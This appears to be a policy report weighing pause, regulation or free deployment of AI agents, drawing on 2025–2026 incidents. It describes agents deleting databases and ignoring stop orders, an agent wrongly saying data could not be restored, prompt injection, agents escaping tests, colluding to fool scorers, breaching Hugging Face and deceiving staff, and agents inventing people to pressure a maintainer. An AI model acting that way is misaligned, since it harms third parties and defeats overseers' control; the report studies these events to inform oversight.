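# Whether to pause, regulate or freely permit the deployment of AI agents

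## AI agents, deployment and the three policy stances

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through tools, with limited human direction. For example, an agent can claim a refund on a company's website, whereas a chatbot would explain how to get one. Companies now sell agents that write and run code, sort email, make purchases and deal with customers. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about the terms on which people may use them. One camp would let anyone use an agent without prior approval and hold them responsible afterwards for any harm. Another would require agents to meet set conditions first, and a third would temporarily stop the use of some agents. The camps disagree partly about the facts, because the record of harms from agents is short and patchy, and partly about what to do until there is better evidence.

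### One task, step by step

Suppose a user gives an AI agent the goal of cancelling a music subscription and getting this month's payment back. The agent's language model drafts a plan (find the account, cancel it, check the refund terms, file a claim) and then makes its first tool call, which is a structured request that ordinary software carries out. This call searches the user's inbox for messages from the streaming company and returns the text of a receipt from sixteen days ago, with an account number. The model reads the receipt and makes its next call, which opens the company's site in a browser. The site offers three months at half price instead of a cancellation. The agent declines, cancels and gets a confirmation. It then reads the refund terms and finds that the company only refunds charges less than fourteen days old.

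Now that the plan has failed, the agent might stop and tell the user, or it might write to customer service to ask for an exception. It might also put a false date in the form, which would serve the goal as typed but is not what the user wanted.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system in which a language model decides which actions to take, in what order and how many, while the task is running. These choices aren't written in advance, and two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the same process as a loop of planning, acting, observing and adjusting. In its example, an agent handling an expense claim finds that a hotel bill exceeds a spending cap it didn't know about, and asks whether it may look up the policy.

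Definitions of an AI agent differ, and in a statute the definition would decide who has to comply. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, says the field has no agreed definition and counts any AI system with tools that let it act. The AI AGENT Act, a bill from Senator Mark Warner, is narrower. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, it covers consumer-facing programs that plan, act and use tools on their own to complete a task. A coding agent used inside a bank meets Anthropic's definition but probably falls outside the bill.

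### Permissions, reversibility and approval

The same agent can be nearly harmless or quite dangerous depending on what surrounds the model. Anthropic lists four components: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails it runs under), the tools, and the environment (the files, sites and systems the agent can reach). Most of the practical control lies in permissions. If the refund agent can read the inbox but can't send mail or use a stored card, the damage it can do is limited, however badly it reasons.

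That limit also applies when an outsider takes control of the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent processes, such as an email with a line telling it to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. Anthropic trains its models to recognise these attacks and monitors traffic for them, but says its combined defences don't guarantee protection. Each extra tool the agent has lets a successful attacker do more.

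Agents' actions also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A user can restart a cancelled subscription in a minute but cannot unsend an email. Some harm is irreversible in the stronger sense that neither stopping the agent nor paying compensation later can repair it, and much of the policy argument is about how likely agents are to cause such harm.

Then there is human approval. In Anthropic's products users can set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". This works for short tasks. Over dozens of steps people start to tune the prompts out, so the company added a mode in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan at the start. That is a sensible trade, but it has a cost which the refund task shows quite well: the user would have approved the plan before anyone had found the fourteen-day rule. (The user can still step in later, if they are watching.)

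The best figures on how much of this protection exists in practice come from one provider, Anthropic. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' software, it estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users were still monitoring the agent, since they interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

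These numbers are only partly reassuring. Claude itself did the classifying, the data stop in early 2026, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. And 0.8% of that sample is still about 8,000 actions. Counting actions one at a time is also a problem because, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues, what a step means depends on the steps before it. Reading a medical record or sending an email may be fine on its own, but an agent that reads the record and then sends an email may have leaked the record.

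### Stages and parties

Policy proposals apply to different stages of an agent's life. Development means training the model and building the agent around it. Pre-deployment testing means trying out the agent before release, in an environment the developer intends to isolate from the outside world. Deployment means putting the agent to work on real systems or for real users.

The line between testing and deployment is not always clear. In 2026 several companies' agents got out of their tests and into other people's systems, as a later section describes. Agents that a company runs on its own code are also a borderline case, but this report counts them as deployed because they work on real systems, even though they have no customers. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, in which OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding tasks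 had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring. A law that takes effect only at public release would not cover either kind of event. That same month US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, including limits on agents' access to tools and networks.

At least five parties have a stake in the refund task. The model developer trained the language model. The agent builder added the harness and tools. The deployer, which could be a bank that offers the agent in its app, put the result into service. The user typed the request. An affected third party, such as the streaming company or a flatmate who shares the account, never agreed to anything. One firm can fill several of these roles, as Anthropic does when it builds Claude Code on its own model. The European Union's AI Act uses a similar chain, which *Regulating AI Agents*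 (2026) sets out as providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers.

The streaming company may well have its own agent, which would make it a deployer too, and the two agents may then be negotiating over one payment. Refund requests are among the worked examples in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance from the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. The regulator tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal.

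Assigning duties is complicated because each party has different information about the agent. A model developer can't foresee every risk that appears once someone else has connected the model to particular tools in a particular setting. *Regulating AI Agents* therefore concludes that risk management has to continue during deployment. The model developer also can't always monitor what the agent is doing. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to group a customer's separate requests into one session, so it may see a single tool call and not the task. The user may see even less. The Regulatory Review describes a shopping agent whose developer has set it to favour retailers that share revenue, through instructions the user never sees. Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls such developers "shadow principals" because they steer the agent but fit no existing category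 in the law of agency.

### Three default rules

The clearest way to tell the policy stances apart is to ask what happens to an agent about which nobody has yet proved anything.

Under permissionless experimentation, AI agents can be deployed by default, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict them. Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a US think tank, is the best-known advocate of this idea, which he calls "permissionless innovation". In a passage reproduced in The Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, he and two co-authors say that innovation should continue unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will seriously harm society. R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* with him describes the alternative as a "mother, may I" approach. Defenders of permissionless innovation allow exceptions. *Counterpoint*, an opinion piece from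 about 2018 in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, accepts that "killer robots", existential threats and police profiling software may need more control.

Under regulation, an agent may run once its builder or deployer has met certain conditions. The builder or deployer carries the burden of proof, but only for those conditions. Warner's bill would require that a user's authorisation be documented, limited in scope and revocable, and that the agent keep records. In the refund task, the user would authorise the agent to cancel the subscription but not to open another, could withdraw that authority partway through, and could read the log afterwards. The company would not have to show that its agent is safe in general. Other conditions are much stricter, such as a licensing scheme under which no agent may run until an official has approved it. Regulation that strict starts to resemble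 a pause with exemptions.

A pause keeps every agent in a defined class switched off, however careful its operator, until someone meets the stated conditions for lifting it. Those who want to resume must show that the conditions are met, which a single company may be unable to do because they can depend on the state of safety research or the conduct of other countries. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he would be open to a verifiable pause on advanced AI if it were "truly global" and included China, which he thinks unlikely. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to impose a pause and ban superintelligence. Both men are talking mainly about the development of advanced AI, and whether a pause would also cover agents already in use depends on the drafting.

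The precautionary principle underlies the pause and much of regulation. It holds that people should restrict an activity that might do serious harm until someone has shown that it is acceptably safe. A weaker version holds only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. How much the principle restricts depends on how "might" is read. If any imaginable harm is enough, the principle forbids shopping agents. If it requires credible evidence of a grave harm, then nearly everyone is precautionary about something, and *Counterpoint* is too.

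Their main objection is that caution also has victims, who are hard to see. *Counterpoint* blames slow US approval of the ulcer drug misoprostol in the 1980s for up to 15,000 deaths. Patients who die waiting are also an irreversible loss, so it isn't enough to reply that a delay can end and a catastrophe can't. A better reply is probably that a mistake that kills some people is terrible but can teach a regulator to do better, while a large enough mistake leaves nobody in a position to correct anything. The two sides disagree about whether agents could cause a mistake that large.

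### Rules beforehand and payment afterwards

An ex ante rule is a requirement that applies before or while an agent is in use, whether or not any harm has occurred. For example, a law might require an agent to ask before spending more than £50. Ex post liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred, as when an agent spends £5,000 and a court makes the deployer pay it back.

Ex ante and ex post rules overlap more than their names suggest. Liability applies after harm occurs, but a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. Many ex ante rules, such as a duty to keep logs, involve no permission. Permissionless deployment is also still subject to law. *Counterpoint* relies on product-defect law, torts, contract and class actions to discipline careless firms. But it also recommends expanding the immunity of intermediaries for what third parties do with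 their services. This fits poorly with its reliance on liability, since a builder of agents could easily claim to be an intermediary.

Compensation after the fact also works only if the victim notices the harm, a court can trace its cause and the defendant has enough money to pay. Agents make the cause harder to trace. Tort law has traditionally looked for a link between someone's intention and the outcome, as The Regulatory Review notes, but an agent can produce results that no person programmed or expected. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), similarly argues that autonomy increases both the benefits and the harms of AI, while accountability becomes harder to trace.

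Some people would rather put off the choice. *Preparing for AI Agent Governance*, a 2025 paper from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, advises governments to collect evidence before they write prescriptive rules, using testbeds and "sandboxes", where firms try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. Part of its case was that unreliable agents were spreading slowly enough to give policymakers time to prepare, an argument that has held up badly since.

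### Mixed positions

A person can consistently support different policies for different agents, such as free use of shopping agents, prior approval for agents that operate power grids and a halt for the most capable models. A bad purchase does little harm, and a court can put it right. A switching error on a grid can cut power to a hospital before anyone reviews the log. The worry about the most capable models is that nobody can say in advance how bad the worst case is.

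In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose that regulators require tests before deployment, set limits for each domain, let insurers price the remaining risk, and put a hard ceiling on agents that could threaten society as a whole. They want to limit "agency" itself, which they split into how rigidly a system holds to its preferences, how far it works without oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal. An agent in critical infrastructure might score low on the first two and high on persistence, for reliability. They would measure these properties from the model's internal activations. The idea is attractive, but legal limits would need a measure that works, and they presented theirs as a hypothesis that still needed testing.

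Mixing stances also poses a practical problem, because the grid agent and the shopping agent may run on the same model. Conditions on use can treat the two differently, but a halt on the model would remove both or push the shopping agent onto a weaker model. Even so, Representative George Whitesides, a co-founder of a new House caucus on AI safety, was right in principle when he told Newsweek that doing nothing or banning AI altogether was "a false choice". The remaining question is which agents belong under which rule, and on what evidence.

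The dispute sharpened in 2026, when agents were already in ordinary use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists coding agents, personal agents that work in the background across office software, and orchestrators that assign tasks to other agents. Two House members responded to testing incidents that summer, including a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, with a bill on security standards for agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) put the number of AI bills in the dozens. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and the White House settled for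 a voluntary accord with the leading companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In November the Democrats won both chambers, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In December, Newsweek reported that AI bills were still in committee. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse.

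## Harms from agents already in use

While Congress has debated, agents in ordinary use have deleted databases, a researcher's email and, reportedly, a finished television season. Enthusiasts have put huge numbers of agents on a shared public website, and criminals have used agents to break into networks. These harms call for different remedies. Tighter permissions can prevent accidental deletions, for example, but they do little against criminals, who choose their own agents' permissions.

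### Accidents

In the best-known early case, in July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out the agent. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), and the project was under a freeze that was supposed to block all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore an earlier version, but he recovered the data by hand. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and improving its tools for restoring data. It also began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

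When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent produced an apology in which it claimed to have panicked. Much of the coverage focused on this claim, which is weak evidence of the cause. A language model asked to explain a deletion will write something plausible from the text available to it, and this one had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered. The record of which commands ran, and with whose permissions, is better evidence of the cause.

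The best-documented case of 2026 is the loss of PocketOS's database on 24 April, because both PocketOS and its hosting company wrote detailed accounts of it. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing changes). The company's founder, Crane, recounts what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent hit a problem with a login credential and chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token could also be used to delete data. The volume held both the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

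The most recent backup that Crane could reach was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental firms no longer had any record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. For more than 30 hours, nobody could tell PocketOS whether the rest of the data still existed. The host, Railway, had kept separate disaster backups off site and restored everything within days, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

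Crane and Railway agree on the sequence of events but not on who was at fault. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited to one purpose. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. More damagingly, Abdelwahab also concedes that a person who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, whereas the volume was deleted immediately if a program sent the same request directly. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

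The agent's instructions prohibited certain destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advisory and that the systems an agent calls must enforce the restrictions. This is correct, because an instruction is only more text for the model to take into account, while a permission check can block the request.

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a system that customers use. Four people told the Financial Times that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour outage followed, according to The Decoder. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but the engineer using it had broader permissions, according to Gizmodo. Amazon disputes that this was an AI accident. It blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could have led to the same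 result with any tool or none. It also said that the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It nonetheless made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

These two accounts are compatible, since the agent chose to make the deletion and its permissions allowed it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same thing, but that doesn't show how often an engineer would. The dispute also affects how incidents are counted. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before the meeting for which the document was prepared. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Outsiders can't check this,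 so the number of recorded incidents depends partly on how companies describe their own failures.

An agent has also deleted a user's personal email. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for a prompt. It is most useful when it has access to everything. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, gave it access to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that it began deleting messages in bulk. Yue ordered it to stop from her phone, but this had no effect, so she ran to the computer to halt it there.

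Some losses caused by agents look permanent. In October 2026 an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the final cut of a whole season of *The Challenge*, a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes months of lost work and a programme that could not air. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the loss at "hundreds of days" of production work. In a smaller case, a law professor lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes after asking a Claude agent to renumber some pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes Claude Code deleting a software developer's files. The outlets hedge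 several of these stories with "reportedly" or "allegedly". Even if every detail is true, money could largely make up for the harm.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, so it has some interest in a high number. The count also can't be turned into a rate without knowing how much people used agents over the same period.

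After an accident in July 2025, Replit began separating its customers' live databases from their test databases. Nine months later, at a different company, an agent working on a test system deleted a live database. Each firm repaired its own product quickly and without any law, which supports those who trust companies to learn from their mistakes. But each repair protected only that firm's customers. Engineers already knew about undo windows and narrow permissions before these accidents. Railway had both, but the agent's request bypassed the undo window, and PocketOS had overlooked the narrow permissions. This is about as good a case as the record offers for a modest rule requiring precautions in advance, since the precautions are cheap and the failure has already repeated itself.

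### Supervision in ordinary use

Accident reports don't cover the days when an agent works as intended. The broadest evidence on ordinary use is still Anthropic's study of its customers' tool calls, which found some human involvement in an estimated 73% of them and classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible. The accidents suggest that both figures should be interpreted cautiously.

A classifier that reads tool calls can recognise a deletion, but whether the data can be recovered depends on the host's backups and deletion delays, which aren't visible in the agent's request. Until April, Railway customers could reverse the deletion of a volume if it was made from the dashboard but, as far as they could tell, not if it was made by direct request. A volume deleted by direct request then turned out to be recoverable, because Railway had kept a copy that PocketOS didn't know about. The 0.8%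 could therefore be too high or too low, and it would change if hosts added undo windows, even if agents behaved exactly as before.

The cases also vary in how closely a person was involved. Yue was watching her agent and knew more about AI safety than almost any other user, but she couldn't stop it from where she was. Lemkin was working with his agent directly. Speed is part of the problem. Anthropic found that experienced users approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that spends an hour writing code, but it offers little protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

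Software can enforce approval more reliably than a user can, but it also has bugs. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly attributed this to a critical bug in the feature meant to restrict the agent to planning. Under a rule that only required human approval, that user would have counted as protected, whereas requiring companies to test whether stop commands work might have led them to find the bug.

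### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Most of the accidents above involved one agent and one owner. In early 2026, OpenClaw also became the basis of a much larger, less controlled experiment.

Thousands of people installed OpenClaw, many of them carelessly. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security, found hundreds of installations whose control panels were open to the internet. Anyone who found one could read the owner's private messages and the passwords and keys the agent used, Krebs on Security reports. The software developer Simon Willison argues that this kind of agent is risky even when its owner sets it up properly. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads material from strangers and can send messages out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Any one of these is manageable, but OpenClaw appealed to people because it had all three.

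At the end of January, an entrepreneur, Matt Schlicht, had his OpenClaw agent build Moltbook, a social network on which only agents could post. Schlicht said he hadn't written any of the code. Within five days the site claimed 1.5 million agents, which had posted more than 124,000 times, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that the site's database was open to outsiders, exposing 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Some of the messages contained working credentials for other services.

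The press focused mostly on the conversations between Moltbook's agents, which included a new religion and proposals for a private language. Platformer found that many of the most popular screenshots were fake, including one that appeared to show an agent publishing its owner's credit card number. Several posts about secret communication seem to have been promoting commercial services. By late February the site had 2.8 million agents. De Mooy (2026), in *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent*, accepts an analysis by Jing Wang which found that 93% of posts received no reply and that there were 88 agents for every human owner. On that reading, Moltbook was largely people using software to act at great scale.

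The main quantitative study of risk on the site is *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026), which examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. (This is Ge Wang, an engineer, not the author of the analysis above.) The study measured how often agents gave each other instructions and whether other agents objected. Manik and Wang listed words and phrases that suggest an instruction, such as "run", "must" and "how to", and counted any post containing at least one of these as "action-inducing". They found 7,173 such posts, or 18.4%.

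The measure is too loose to show that nearly a fifth of the posts were dangerous. The word list also includes "do", "use" and "should", so a post arguing that agents should use kinder language would qualify. Manik and Wang acknowledge this, and that they have no information on whether any agent carried out an instruction.

Manik and Wang also found that posts with instructions drew a larger share of warnings in reply than other posts did, and slightly less endorsement. They interpret this as an early form of self-regulation among agents. The evidence for that is thin, and it doesn't justify relaxing rules in the expectation that agents will police one another. There was only about one comment for every seven posts, so most instructions probably got no reply, and across the whole site endorsements still outnumbered warnings. They also treat everything on Moltbook as the work of autonomous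 agents, but Platformer points out that it can be impossible to tell whether a person dictated a given post.

De Mooy draws a different lesson from Moltbook. She argues that harm can come from the way agents interact even when no single model breaks a policy, so testing them one at a time would miss it. Her best example is the marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons, where malicious agent personas recruited other agents into cryptocurrency scams. She may well be right about interaction, but the exposed database, the largest documented harm on Moltbook, is a much weaker example. It was an ordinary configuration mistake on a website that nobody had checked, and a routine security review would probably have found it.

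Also in February 2026, an agent published a post attacking a software maintainer, who was not its user and had no say over its permissions. The harm therefore fell on someone other than the person who chose to run the agent. In the deletion cases, that person usually bore most of the loss, which gives them a reason to be careful. A published attack is also hard to undo, since readers may remember it after the post is taken down.

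### Attackers who use agents

Among the recorded harms from agents, misuse has grown fastest and is the hardest to measure. In February 2026 Amazon's cloud division described an attacker with limited technical skill who used several commercial AI services to plan and carry out break-ins. Over five weeks the attacker compromised more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries, Krebs on Security reports, moving on to easier targets when one was well defended. Amazon concluded that AI had helped the attacker work more efficiently and at a larger scale, but had not given them deeper skill.

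The agent that causes harm can also be the victim's own. In January an attacker used prompt injection to exploit an automated AI process at Cline, the maker of a coding assistant. As a result, thousands of machines received a copy of OpenClaw with full system access, without their owners' consent. The security firm Grith observed that developers had authorised Cline to act for them, and that Cline, once compromised, had passed this authority to an agent they had never evaluated. A legal requirement for documented user consent would not have helped much, because the users had consented to the tool that gave the attacker access.

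In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that private security companies were also tracking a rise.

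The NCSC attributes these attacks to "agentic offensive frameworks", agents that security professionals built to test their clients' defences and that criminals now use too. It names six. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network.

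Martin gives no number of attacks before or after September, so the size of the increase is unknown. The NCSC's claim is also only about AI-assisted attacks, which could multiply without raising the total if criminals were merely switching tools. The attribution to agents seems to rest on reports from affected organisations and on current frameworks being "noisy", meaning that they leave obvious traces. The attacks the NCSC has identified therefore probably did involve agents, but attacks using a quieter framework could go uncounted, and the agency warns that future frameworks may be built for stealth. The trend is credible because the NCSC sees many incidents first hand, but it isn't enough to calculate how much harm agents have added.

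The NCSC is more definite about the mechanism. It says that attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked, but made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. It also says that standard security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. This is largely an argument for better defences and against new limits on agents, but it is incomplete. The attacker in Amazon's case skipped well-defended targets, so an organisation that improves its security protects itself but may only send the attacker to another target. Total harm falls when most organisations improve their security, and cheap agents leave them less time to do so.

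Restrictions on deployment would affect only some of this activity. The attacker in Amazon's case relied on commercial services, whose providers can close an account or refuse a request. The frameworks the NCSC describes often run on cheap open-weight models or on access bought from illegal resellers. An open-weight model's parameters are public, so anyone can run it and no one can recall it. A halt that bound only law-abiding companies would leave those copies running and might also deprive defenders of agents.

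## The 2026 testing incidents and what each side made of them

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents had acted against real companies or people during tests of the agents' hacking skill. The testers had told the agents to attack, but only inside an exercise. Senator Sanders soon cited the incidents as grounds for a pause, while critics of a pause drew nearly the opposite conclusion.

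### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Developers run these tests to learn what a model could do if misused and what safeguards it needs before release. OpenAI was using one called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. The company had lowered the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

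Agents had been getting around both restrictions for weeks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run first left a message for others on 12 May, and another reached the internet two weeks later. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

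On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team blocked the route it knew about and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. But the people leading the response didn't know about the board, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

The best outside account of what followed is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They investigated at OpenAI's invitation for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board over the next few days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and they worked together to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce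 the flags, but they had also read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring software would check how an agent obtained its flag. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or services.

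Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and made it public on 16 July. It knew then that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An alert at OpenAI on 19 July finally led to an investigation, which connected the two events the next day, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) first described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", then added a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never meant to release. The prototype did most of the work, and Greenblatt's summary of the outside investigation puts the share of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model, at roughly 5%.

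In its August account, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. The account's most troubling evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought (the text a model writes to itself as it works). One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part after reading the board. OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised messaging had become more common over a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had sometimes rewarded the cheating. If that is right, OpenAI's training was part of the cause, and a better-sealed test would have contained the behaviour without removing it.

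The outside investigators could check only some of this. They spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. Their remit did not cover the training incidents in May, the company's response or the strength of its safeguards. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone, although a company is unlikely to invent a story that makes it look bad.

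### Anthropic's two accounts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests, had supplied the test environment in each case. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, so none of the models had to break out of the test environment.

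The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address. In four runs the model attacked the real company, and it reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning, but it never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library that programmers use. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the computers'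 clocks showed the year 2026.

The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic's first conclusion was fairly hopeful. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure to get models to act as their developers intend), and it noted that the newest model had behaved best. Six weeks later it took much of that back. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. A much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Anthropic now says it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

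The revision rests largely on resampling, in which researchers restarted a model partway through the recorded run, changed the evidence it saw and watched whether it acted differently. With Mythos 5, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. Only unambiguous proof stopped it. The research model went on attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to "biased reasoning", meaning that the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and to "recklessness".

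This is good work, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that made its own models look worse. But the company is still investigating itself. It has signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks, but METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR released in October, is a separate and lighter exercise based only on what Anthropic had written in that report.

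### The Institute's case and Meta's

The AISI case is different because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being vigilant.

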